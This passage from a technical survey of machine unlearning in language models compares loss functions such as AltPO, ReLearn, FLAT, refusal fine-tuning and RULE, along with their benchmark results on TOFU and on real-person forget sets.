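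Nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated these experiments. Shankar and colleagues describe the method without testing it. *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author as the original, lists Smoothed Gradient Ascent among its baselines on Llama-2-7B. The method's three scores are identical to the earlier ones for retrieved counter-examples, so the team almost certainly copied them. The table leaves out the version with generated counter-examples, whose forget quality of 0.2657 is higher than the 0.1650 reported for the paper's own refusal-based method.

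The three models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Pang and colleagues used only the smallest TOFU forget set. *SAGE* (2026), which tests other unlearning methods, covers Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and all three forget sets. Its results suggest that the smallest set is a poor guide to the others. On the 1-billion-parameter model, negative preference optimization reduced model utility only from 0.598 to 0.588 on the 1% task, but to 0.437 on the 5% task. Smoothed Gradient Ascent might have more damage to prevent on the larger sets, which would be a harder test of its counter-examples than two batches of questions.

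## Training on alternate answers

Smoothed Gradient Ascent computes a separate loss for the forget example and for each counter-example, then adds the losses. For Alternate Preference Optimization (AltPO), Mekala and colleagues generated answers with changed facts and used a single loss to compare each original answer with its replacement. They adapted this loss from direct preference optimization, which developers normally use to train chatbots on people's judgements about which of two replies is better.

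### Direct preference optimization

Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. In AltPO, the generated answer $y_a$ is preferred and the original answer $y_f$ is rejected. A frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as a reference. The loss depends on a margin, which measures how much the model has shifted from the original answer towards the new one:

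$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(\beta m).$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The margin starts at zero because the model and its frozen copy begin as identical. The loss falls as the margin grows.

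The size of each update is proportional to $2\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is 1 at the start. The first step is therefore the same as gradient ascent on the original answer plus ordinary training on the new one. Later steps shrink as the margin $m$ grows. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-probability of the new answer has risen by 10 and that of the original has fallen by 20, then the margin is 30 and the factor has dropped to about 0.09. For an original answer of 20 tokens, a fall of 20 means that the average token has about 37% of its earlier probability.

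Without the term for the new answer, this loss becomes negative preference optimization, which *CALIBURN* (2026) also describes as preference training with no preferred answer.

The loss depends only on how much the new answer's log-probability changes relative to the original's. The model would also reach a margin of 30 if the new answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the original's fell by 35. Both answers would be less likely than before, and some other text would be more likely. Training on a preferred answer therefore does not guarantee that the model will learn to give it.

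### AltPO's loss and scores

AltPO averages the preference loss over several generated answers and adds ordinary training on the retain set, with weight $w_r$:

$$L_{\text{AltPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{y_a}\big[L_{\text{DPO}}(y_a,y_f\mid x_f)\big]-w_r\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_r).$$

This loss is gentler because the two answers are similar. The original answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa and the alternate answer, which mentions a florist and a chef, both begin "The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa are". The model assigns these words the same probability in both answers, so they cancel out of the margin and training doesn't change their probability. If the preferred answer were "I don't know", nothing would cancel, and training would also lower the probability of the ordinary words that open the original answer.

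Mekala and colleagues tested this directly by keeping the same loss but using stock refusals as the preferred answers. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the share of replies to forget questions that GPT-4o-mini judged coherent and consistent with the question.

| Method | Forget quality, 1% | Forget quality, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Model utility, 10% | Coherent replies, 10% |
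|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimization | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 20% |
| Refusals preferred | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 65% |
| AltPO | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 86% |

On the two larger tasks, AltPO's advantage over negative preference optimization in forget quality is smaller than the variation between runs. Its main benefit is more coherent answers. After negative preference optimization, the model answered a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father in broken fragments. After AltPO, a model asked about both parents invented an answer in which they were an actor and a military officer. Most of AltPO's remaining failures were small changes to a person's name.

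With refusals, every reply on the 1% task was coherent, but model utility fell from 0.62 to 0.52. On the 10% task, the model answered a question about Elvin Mammadov's father with "hh alloof. hopefully." The loss permits this kind of failure because it can make the original answer less likely without making the preferred one likely.

Mekala and colleagues also ran a gibberish detector on the replies and compared its scores for the unlearned and retrained models, using the same statistical test as forget quality. On the 10% task, AltPO's p-value was 0.92, while the other two methods' were practically zero. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, AltPO's p-value was 0.00003, so its replies were easy to tell apart from the retrained model's. Its forget quality there was still 0.51.

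### Later tests of AltPO

Two later comparisons are less favourable. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) ran eight methods on TOFU's 10% task with Llama-3.2-1B. It scored forgetting, privacy and utility from 0 to 1 and took their harmonic mean. Vineeth Dorna and Anmol Mekala were the main contributors to both this paper and AltPO, so a faulty implementation of AltPO is unlikely.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
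|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

AltPO's forgetting score was twice the retrained model's, which means it had made the original answers less likely than they would be for a model that had never seen them. An attacker can notice this, so AltPO's privacy score is low. SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimization, lowered the likelihood of the original answers to about the right level.

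How each team chose its settings probably explains part of the difference. For the original paper, Mekala and colleagues picked the learning rate, $\beta$ and retain weight that gave the best combination of forget quality and model utility. Measuring forget quality requires a retrained model. Dorna and colleagues tried 27 settings for each method but chose among them without a retrained model, as a real developer would have to. They also warn that combining the scores differently changes the ranking considerably.

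*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AltPO on RWKU, a benchmark for making models forget 200 real public figures. On Llama-3-8B, AltPO reduced accuracy on forget questions from 92% to 28%, but it also reduced accuracy on questions the model should still answer from 92% to 53%. Negative preference optimization reduced the two scores to 35% and 73%. AltPO therefore lost 0.61 percentage points of retained knowledge for each point of forgetting, compared with 0.33 for negative preference optimization.

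This damage may not show up on TOFU because the fictional authors in it have no links to one another, while public figures share films, families and home towns with people the model should remember. The retain loss could also matter. Mekala and colleagues attributed an earlier preference method's poor utility on RWKU to its lack of a retain loss.

### Removing one signal at a time

Mekala and colleagues tested which parts of AltPO mattered by removing the negative signal, the positive signal or the preference formula. In the versions that used plain likelihood instead of the preference formula, they made the new answers more likely with ordinary training and the original answer less likely with gradient ascent. All the results are for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 10% task.

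| Training on forget questions | Forget quality | Model utility | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers only, plain likelihood | $2.2\times10^{-15}$ | 0.63 | 87% |
| New answers only, preference loss | $2.5\times10^{-12}$ | 0.61 | 95% |
| Original answer lowered only | 0.68 | 0.64 | 52% |
| Both signals, plain likelihood | 0.14 | 0.61 | 49% |
| Both signals, preference loss (AltPO) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 88% |

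The share of coherent replies is the least reliable column, because its values differ across the paper for what appears to be the same model. For negative preference optimization, it is 52% here and 20% in the main comparison. For plain training on new answers, it is 87% here and 97% in an appendix. The differences in forget quality are far too large to come from such inconsistency.

After training only on new answers, the model was still easy to distinguish from the retrained one. Before unlearning, forget quality was $2.2\times10^{-20}$, which with 400 questions corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.34 between the two models' distributions of truth ratios. Training only on new answers reduced the gap to about 0.29 or 0.26, and AltPO reduced it to about 0.05.

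The definition of the truth ratio suggests why. Suppose the paraphrased true answer has an adjusted probability of 0.60 and the false answers average 0.12, giving a ratio of 0.2. Teaching the model to say "florist" takes probability from everything else. If it halves both figures, to 0.30 and 0.06, the ratio is still 0.2. The model now says "florist", but the true answer is still five times as likely as the average false one. To raise the ratio, training has to lower the true answer's probability proportionally more than the false answers', which the negative signal does explicitly.

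The plain likelihood version with both signals initially makes the same updates as AltPO. But its negative signal never weakens, so it keeps lowering the original answer's probability after the model has stopped giving that answer. Forget quality reached only 0.14, and half the replies were incoherent.

This version resembles Smoothed Gradient Ascent with generated counter-examples, which also combines gradient ascent on one answer with ordinary training on several others. Unlike that method, it has a retain loss and uses invented facts instead of refusals. Even so, the result suggests that Smoothed Gradient Ascent would benefit from a loss whose negative part fades.

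### How many answers to use

Mekala and colleagues varied the number of generated answers for each question. They also measured self-confidence, the probability that the model assigned to its own replies to questions in the forget set. The gaps in the table are approximate, converted from the p-values.

| Answers per question | Forget quality | Approximate gap | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
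| 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 0 | 0.89 |

A model trained on a single alternate answer can come to assign "florist" as high a probability as it once assigned "civil engineer" for the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. If it is trained on five different answers, the best it can do is spread its probability among them. This also raises the probability of other professions, because the model learns that the sentence needs a job but that no particular job is correct. The truth ratio uses a separate set of false answers, so it should improve when the model becomes generally uncertain, but much less when the model shifts its probability to one new false answer.

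Mekala and colleagues consider low self-confidence desirable because software can filter out low-confidence answers. But the retrained model, which is the usual standard, has a self-confidence of 0.89, so adding answers moves the unlearned model away from that standard on this measure.

The reason ten answers did worse than five is not clear, but it may be the training schedule. Mekala and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant by using two epochs for five answers, which implies one epoch for ten. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first epoch. If they did both with ten answers, the learning rate would have reached its full value only at the end of training.

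The benefit of five answers also depends on which model writes them. When the base Llama-2-7B wrote them, forget quality was 0.44 with one answer per question and 0.71 with five. With one answer from the TOFU-trained model, it was only 0.06. The extra answers may have partly compensated for weaknesses in the TOFU-trained model's answers. Five is a reasonable default for a developer who has the resources, but one good answer may give much of the same benefit.

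Ye and colleagues argue that conflicting answers are harmful. They trained Llama-3-8B on invented biographical passages about public figures, in which Stephen King might be born in Beijing in one passage and Tokyo in another. They then compared the gradients for pairs of passages about the same person. The gradients pointed in opposing directions for nearly half the pairs of invented passages, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true passages.

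They then had a language model invent one consistent profile for each person and write 500 passages from it, and they discarded any passage that departed from the profile. This removed almost all the opposing gradients. They also trained on mixtures of consistent and unconstrained passages.

| Share of consistent passages | Accuracy on forget questions | Accuracy on retained questions | TriviaQA |
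|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.8% | 57.2% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 50.2% | 57.7% | 47.6% |
| 90% | 50.9% | 63.4% | 47.8% |
| 100% | 37.6% | 56.6% | 44.1% |

Full consistency improved forgetting by 11 percentage points. It did not protect retained knowledge, although Ye and colleagues suggest that conflicts could be a main reason for damage to that knowledge. Accuracy on retained questions was about the same whether none or all of the passages were consistent, and the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, was lowest with full consistency.

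The two teams' results are compatible because the teams measured different things. Ye and colleagues counted how often the model still gave the true answer, and a firmly learned false biography is good at displacing it. Mekala and colleagues measured how closely the model resembled one that had never learned the answer, which would not be expected to strongly favor any one false biography. A developer could try to get both benefits by writing five complete, internally consistent profiles for each person. This would avoid absurdities such as a father younger than his son, without training the model to favor one profile.

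### Learning without pushing down

ReLearn, the method of Xu and colleagues that replaces private facts with vague answers, has no negative signal. Its loss has three parts:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde D_f\cup D_g}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\text{KL}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first part is the ordinary training loss on the rewritten forget data $\tilde D_f$ and general questions $D_g$, and the second is the same loss on the retain set. The third is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on the retain set have moved from those of the original model $\theta_0$. The loss doesn't include the original private answers, so they become less likely only because training makes the new answers more likely.

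Xu and colleagues count a reply as forgotten if its score for key details is below 0.3 or if it contradicts the original answer. They count it as retained if the score is above 0.3 and it does not contradict the reference. The table gives the share of replies that met each condition for Llama-2-7B.

| Method | KnowUnDo, forgotten | KnowUnDo, retained | TOFU 10%, forgotten | TOFU 10%, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
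| Before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Gradient difference | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Negative preference optimization with retain training | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

ReLearn removed less of the targeted knowledge than the other methods but preserved much more of the other knowledge. Three volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5 and gave ReLearn 4.30 for forgetting, 4.72 for relevance and 4.90 for fluency. Negative preference optimization scored 4.82 for forgetting but only about 1.2 for relevance and fluency, because its replies often repeated a word such as "at". ReLearn barely changed general ability, with MMLU accuracy falling from 45.2% to 44.9%.

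The retention score on KnowUnDo is a better guide to practice than the one on TOFU, because Xu and colleagues tested KnowUnDo retention on questions separate from the training data, while the TOFU test reused training questions. Retention on KnowUnDo was 0.74, or 0.66 with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

The baselines may also be unusually weak. When Xu and colleagues tested negative preference optimization on TOFU, it produced strings of line breaks and a perplexity above ten million, whereas Mekala and colleagues preserved full model utility with the same method on the same task. Xu and colleagues did not test AltPO.

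Xu and colleagues spent $0.42 on the KnowUnDo data, which covered about 1.15 million input tokens and 310,000 output tokens. At that price, the cost of writing new answers is hardly a reason to avoid the method for a small forget set, though it would grow with the number of examples.

### Whether positive training is enough

In AltPO's ablations, training only on new answers left the knowledge almost intact, yet ReLearn appears to succeed with only positive training. The results most likely differ because the measures differ. Xu and colleagues evaluated ReLearn on what the model wrote, while forget quality measures how the model ranks prewritten true and false answers. A model that writes "florist" but still ranks "civil engineer" above every other job would pass the first test and fail the second.

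Forget quality deserves more weight as evidence about knowledge. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on TOFU's forget set in various forms and 30 on similar data without it, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the truth ratio scored 0.95 and ROUGE-L, which compares written replies with the reference, scored 0.79. They did not test ReLearn's measure. It ignores ordinary words and should detect leaks better than ROUGE-L, but it is still based only on the reply.

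Their comparison of methods also suggests that the negative signal is needed. Ordinary training on refusals gave a forgetting score of 0.08, close to the score of 0 before unlearning. A preference loss that favoured refusals over the original answers scored 0.56.

ReLearn's unlearning could be more thorough than that of AltPO's positive-only versions. It trains on four wordings of each question and on sentence completions, so the new answers cover more of the contexts in which the old ones could appear. Its forgetting rate rose by 6.9% under a jailbreak prompt, which is written to get around a model's restrictions, and by 1.4% when Xu and colleagues stored the weights in a less precise number format. The forgetting rate of negative preference optimization fell by 9.1% and 18.2% in the same tests. These results are encouraging, but they too depend on written replies.

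For now, positive training looks sufficient for changing a model's replies, but probably not for making the model resemble one that never knew the facts. The difference matters most when a user can see the model's probabilities or ask it to choose among several answers. Calculating ReLearn's forget quality would largely settle whether positive training can produce that resemblance. The calculation requires a retrained model, which is easy to make for TOFU's 10% task, the one Xu and colleagues used.

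### Training on the model's own replies

A negative training signal can also reveal what the model was trained to forget. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions. After negative preference optimization, the correct answer was often the least likely option, especially when one option had a very low probability. An attacker could find the forgotten fact by choosing the option with the lowest probability.

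Scholten and colleagues' alternative, Partial Model Collapse, uses only positive training, and the model generates the new answers itself. Model collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when developers repeatedly train a model on its own output. Scholten and colleagues cause it deliberately, but only for forget questions. At each step, the current model writes several replies to a forget question. The method picks the reply that overlaps least with the model's original answer and trains the model on it, alongside ordinary training on the retain set. The updated model then writes the next set of replies, so replies like the selected one become more common.

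Under ideal conditions, the replies provably converge to the highest possible score if the model initially has some chance of producing a reply with that score. In practice, the number of samples per question matters. If one reply in ten has no overlap with the original answer, ten samples include at least one such reply 65% of the time, and twenty do 88% of the time. Phi-1.5 needed at least ten samples per question to converge to replies with the highest score, and even then it took until the eighth epoch.

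Scholten and colleagues emphasise that the method doesn't train on the private answers. It still uses them indirectly, because the selection rule compares each reply with the model's answer before unlearning, which was almost identical to the private one. The first few rounds may also train the model on replies that contain private details.

The team compared Partial Model Collapse with six other methods on Phi-1.5 and Llama-3.2-3B, and with most of them on Gemma-3-12B, using 100 settings for each method. Partial Model Collapse gave the best combinations of forgetting and utility on all three models. General ability declined slightly in most tests. MMLU accuracy fell from 60.4% to 59.2% on Llama and from 71.5% to 69.3% on Gemma. The largest loss was on Phi-1.5, whose accuracy on an easy science test fell from 76.2% to 68.9%. Unlearning took about 20 minutes on Llama and 200 on Gemma, using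 one graphics processor.

Scholten and colleagues measured forgetting by the lack of overlap between the reply and the true answer, so a blank reply got the best possible score. Llama-3.2-3B usually learned to end its reply immediately. The other common results were invented answers, gibberish and refusals such as "There is no public information". The method removes the private text, but the developer has little control over what replaces it unless the selection rule also rewards sensible replies.

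The blank replies also make the method's most impressive result harder to interpret. Scholten and colleagues drew 100 replies to each question from the unlearned Llama model, and in a further test forced each reply to begin with "The answer is:". Almost none of the replies overlapped with the true answers. A model that has learned to give blank replies would do equally well, so these tests don't show that the model has lost the knowledge. The multiple-choice test, run on Phi-1.5, is better evidence, and it did not show the telltale drop in the correct answer's probability.

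Newer methods give the developer more control over the replacement. *CiPO* (2026), designed for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, returns to preference training and repeats it in rounds. Its loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log P(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_{t-1}|}\log P(y_{t-1}\mid x)-\gamma\Big).$$

Here $y_c$ is a counterfactual response and $y_{t-1}$ is apparently the model's own response from the previous round. Dividing by the lengths $|y_c|$ and $|y_{t-1}|$ keeps a long chain of reasoning from being scored as unlikely just because it is long, and $\gamma$ sets how far the preferred response must score above the rejected one. The loss needs no frozen copy of the model. Because the rejected response is updated, the model trains against its latest response, whereas AltPO keeps training against the same original answer.

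*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) uses a modified copy of the model in place of written counter-examples. The copy has flatter attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next prediction. Flattening it weakens the associations needed to recall a fact. The method then trains the original model to match the copy's predictions on forget prompts. The paper reports coherent replies and little loss of utility. Like Partial Model Collapse, the method takes its training target from the model itself, but the target is a full set of probabilities at each token, so training can also change how the model ranks answers it does not give.

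## Training a model to refuse, and how refusals spread

Stock refusals are the easiest counter-examples to produce. A developer can write a list of them once and use it for every removal request, without a generator or a search through retain data. "I don't know" contains no facts, so training on it can't accidentally teach the model a private detail, as a carelessly generated answer can. It is also a fluent sentence, unlike most output after gradient ascent. The drawback is that a model trained on refusals often refuses questions it should still answer.

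### Refusals as training targets

The simplest method replaces the answer to each forget question with a refusal and then trains the model in the ordinary way. Maini and colleagues used it as a baseline for TOFU, drawing refusals at random from their list of a hundred. If $D_{\text{idk}}$ is the list and $y'$ a refusal from it, the loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\;y'\in D_{\text{idk}}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

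This loss doesn't include the original answer, so the model stops giving it only because the refusal replaces it. Pang and colleagues list the method as "preference optimization", although it doesn't compare two answers, and Zhang and colleagues call it IDK+RT in their work on negative preference optimization. "Refusal fine-tuning" is a clearer name. Mekala and colleagues tested the true preference version, which treats a refusal as the preferred answer, against AltPO.

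Yao and colleagues tried refusals as a variant of their own method, whose loss for a forget prompt $x_f$ and an ordinary prompt $x_n$ is

$$L=\epsilon_1\log P_\theta(y_f\mid x_f)-\epsilon_2\log P_\theta(y'\mid x_f)+\epsilon_3\,\text{KL}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_n)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n)\big).$$

The first term applies gradient ascent to the harmful answer, the second trains the model on a replacement answer, and the third keeps the model's predictions on ordinary prompts close to those of the original model $\theta_0$. The replacement is normally a random reply to another prompt, but in the variant it was always "I can't assist it."

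On OPT-1.3B, the variant reduced harmful replies to unseen harmful prompts from 53% to 3%. Leaving out the second term gave the same 3%, but the replies were mostly blank space or repeated characters. A reward model, which scores reply quality, rated answers to ordinary questions slightly higher after unlearning with the refusal than before. Yao and colleagues note that a developer could get much the same result without training on refusals, by using software to detect nonsense and replace it with a stock reply.

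Refusals did little visible harm here, but the test was easy because the model could tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones by subject. The harmful prompts were requests for insults or advice on crime, and the ordinary ones were factual questions. Yao and colleagues warn that the model can learn to rely on an even easier cue, format alone, if the forget data are questions and answers and the ordinary data are book text. Neither cue works in TOFU, because its forget and retain questions have the same format, the same kind of subject and often the same wording.

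### FLAT

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data*, proposed a method called FLAT, which contrasts a template answer such as "I don't know" with the original one. It needs no retain set and no frozen copy of the model. For each answer, it starts from the average probability of the tokens:

$$\bar P(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i}P_\theta(y_i\mid x_f,y_{<i}).$$

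The aim is to maximise an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the template answers $y_e$ and the original answers $y_f$. In practice, this gives the loss

$$L_{\text{FLAT}}=-g^*\big(\bar P(y_e)\big)+f^*\big(g^*(\bar P(y_f))\big),$$

where the choice of divergence determines the functions $g^*$ and $f^*$. For the total variation divergence, the loss is

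$$L_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\tanh\bar P(y_f)-\tfrac12\tanh\bar P(y_e).$$

If the original answer starts with an average probability of 0.95 and the refusal with 0.20, FLAT's loss is 0.27. The loss falls to −0.21 if training lowers the answer's probability to 0.30 and raises the refusal's to 0.90. Average probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so FLAT's loss cannot fall below −0.38, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no lower bound.

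A refusal can have a high average token probability even if the model almost never starts one, because once a reply has begun "I don't", the word "know" is likely. If the first of five tokens has a probability of 0.01 and the other four have 0.90 each, the average is 0.72. Raising the first token's probability to 0.90 would add only 0.18 to the average, although whether the model refuses at all depends on that token.

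This may explain why FLAT seems to produce few refusals on TOFU. After training on the 1% task, Llama-2-7B's replies to questions about the forget set had a ROUGE-L between 0.44 and 0.52, depending on the divergence, and the retrained model scored 0.41. A model that usually said "I don't know" would score much lower. FLAT's good model utility on this task (0.63 before unlearning and 0.64 after) is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn to refuse without side effects.

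Wang and colleagues also replaced the refusals with random ordinary answers. With total variation as the divergence on Llama-2-7B, forget quality was 0.054 with refusals and 0.007 with ordinary answers, while ROUGE-L on the retain set was 0.88 with refusals and 0.96 with ordinary answers. With the other three divergences, training on refusals also made this model forget more and damaged its retained answers more. The results for the two smaller models, Phi-1.5B and OPT-2.7B, are less reliable because two rows for ordinary answers are identical in every column.

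On MUSE-News, models trained with FLAT scored 38.5 and 31.8 on retained articles with two of the divergences and almost zero with the other two, while the retrained model scored 55.0. FLAT has no term that protects knowledge of the retained articles. Cong and colleagues add that FLAT moves probability towards a hand-designed safe answer without estimating what a retrained model would output.

### Why one reply spreads to other questions

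"I don't know" is a possible reply to any question, so a model can satisfy the refusal part of the loss with a rule that doesn't depend on the question. Such a rule wouldn't work for an invented answer, such as one saying that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a florist, because that answer names her and fits only a question about her parents.

The retain loss should prevent universal refusal, since the retain questions have real answers. But the model must learn to tell forget questions from retain questions. When two questions are as similar as TOFU's Kuwait City and Tel Aviv questions, refusing both is easier to learn than refusing one, at least until the retain loss corrects this.

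Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, argue that the usual retain losses don't address the damage done by refusal fine-tuning. These losses keep retained answers likely, which is a sensible defence against gradient ascent because it lowers the probability of retained answers along with forgotten ones. Refusal fine-tuning hardly changes the probability of the original answers. It raises the probability of refusals on forget questions, and this carries over to retain questions because they look so similar. On TOFU's 5% task, ROUGE-L on the retain set fell almost in parallel with ROUGE-L on the forget set, as the model refused most questions in both.

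A model can stop giving an answer even though the answer stays likely, probably because the first token determines whether the model answers or refuses. Suppose a retained answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. If training lowers the first to 0.30 and raises "I", the first word of a refusal, to 0.60, the model will normally begin a refusal. The average token probability of the true answer falls only from 0.99 to 0.96, and its average loss rises only from 0.01 to 0.07. A developer who watched the retain loss could easily miss this change, but would see it in a few sampled replies.

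### Refusal baselines on TOFU and on real people

Pang and colleagues ran refusal fine-tuning and the preference version on TOFU's 1% task, as baselines for Smoothed Gradient Ascent.

| Model and method | Model utility | ROUGE-L, forget set | ROUGE-L, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | | | |
| Before unlearning | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Refusals preferred | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
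| **OPT-2.7B** | | | |
| Before unlearning | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Refusals preferred | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| **Phi-1.5B** | | | |
| Before unlearning | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Refusals preferred | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.74 |

On OPT-2.7B, refusal fine-tuning did more harm than gradient ascent. Gradient ascent left model utility at 0.49 and retain-set ROUGE-L at 0.64, while refusal fine-tuning left retain-set ROUGE-L at 0.36. If a refusal scores about 0.04 and the other replies were as good as before, the model refused more than half of the questions it should have answered.

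The starting score of 0.88 is probably too high. OPT-2.7B learned the forget and retain sets in the same fine-tuning run, yet it scored only 0.75 on the forget set, and Wang and colleagues report 0.75 for the retain set too. The conclusion still holds, because a fall from 0.75 to 0.36 is more than half. Wang and colleagues report similar results for refusal fine-tuning on this model, with a utility of 0.44 and a retain-set score of 0.40.

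Llama-2-7B refused most forget questions and still answered nearly all the others. A larger model may be better at telling the authors apart, but the small forget set probably also helped. When Yuan and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B on all three TOFU tasks, refusal methods preserved utility fairly well on the 1% task, but utility fell quickly on the 5% and 10% tasks. Phi-1.5B kept its utility, apparently because it had not learned to refuse very often. Its forget-set score after refusal fine-tuning was 0.50, above the retrained model's 0.43.

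Yuan and colleagues also made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people. They used questions about 20 other people for the retain loss and tested the model on 20 more, whom they call neighbours. Their utility score is a harmonic mean like TOFU's, but it adds measures of repetition, meaning and factual correctness. The last three columns show percentage accuracy on TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school arithmetic problems).

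| Method | Neighbour utility | Forgetting | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.61 | 0.30 | 51.1 | 63.8 | 75.5 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.82 | 24.8 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| Refusals preferred | 0.00 | 0.86 | 8.6 | 62.2 | 72.5 |
| Refusal fine-tuning with answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.82 | 33.6 | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Utility falls to zero if any one of its measures is zero, so a utility of zero doesn't mean that every reply was a refusal. Still, Yuan and colleagues conclude that the first two methods treated the neighbours almost like the people to be forgotten. The damage to general ability depended on the form of the question. Accuracy fell by half or more on TriviaQA, whose short factual questions resemble those in the forget set, but barely fell on multiple-choice questions and arithmetic. A developer who tested general ability only with MMLU, which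 is multiple-choice, would therefore miss the damage.

### Answer preservation

The last row of the table shows the remedy proposed by Yuan and colleagues. They replaced the ordinary retain loss with an answer-preservation loss, which for a retain question $x$ compares the true answer $y$ with a refusal $y'$:

$$L_{\text{AP}}=-\frac1\beta\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_\theta(y'\mid x)}\Big).$$

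This reverses the preference version of refusal training. On a retain question, the true answer is the preferred one and the refusal is the rejected one. Training raises the first and lowers the second, with a strength of

$$W=\frac{1}{1+\big(P_\theta(y\mid x)/P_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)^{\beta}}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-probability of the true answer is 20 higher than that of the refusal, $W$ is 0.12. $W$ rises to 0.5 when the two log-probabilities are equal, and to 0.88 when the refusal's is 20 higher. The correction is therefore weak while the model still answers, but becomes strong as refusals start to spread.

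With this loss, neighbour utility was 0.53 instead of zero, and forgetting was unchanged. The TriviaQA score rose from 24.8% to 33.6%, still well below the 51.1% before unlearning. The loss seems to protect answers to questions like those in its retain set, which were about people, much better than it protects general knowledge.

A longer experiment supports this reading. Yuan and colleagues had a model forget TOFU's fictional authors a tenth at a time, over nine successive rounds, and used only the authors not yet forgotten as the retain set. Towards the end, overall utility fell almost to zero. The model still answered questions about the remaining fictional authors well, but it failed on real authors and world facts. Most of this loss disappeared when they added unrelated instructions from a public dataset to the retain set.

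### Rewarding answers near the boundary

Preserving a model's other answers requires a retain set, but the examples in it may not be the ones most at risk of being refused. In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write at-risk examples by keeping the structure of each forget question and swapping the person. A question about Stephen King might become the same question about J.K. Rowling, which the trained model should still answer.

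RULE first applies refusal fine-tuning to a small part of the forget set. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the highly rewarded ones more common. The reward depends on which kind of question the model received:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12[\text{refuses}]+\tfrac12[\text{names the person}] & \text{forget question}\\[2pt]\tfrac12[\text{does not refuse}]+\tfrac12[\text{ROUGE-L}>\tau] & \text{boundary question}\end{cases}$$

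Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. ROUGE-L compares the reply with the original model's answer, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Naming the person is meant to tie the refusal to that person. A reply such as "I don't know anything about Stephen King" scores 1, and a bare "I don't know" scores 0.5. But a correct answer that names King also scores 0.5. The reward has no penalty for revealing a fact, so a reply that declined to answer and then gave the answer could score 1.

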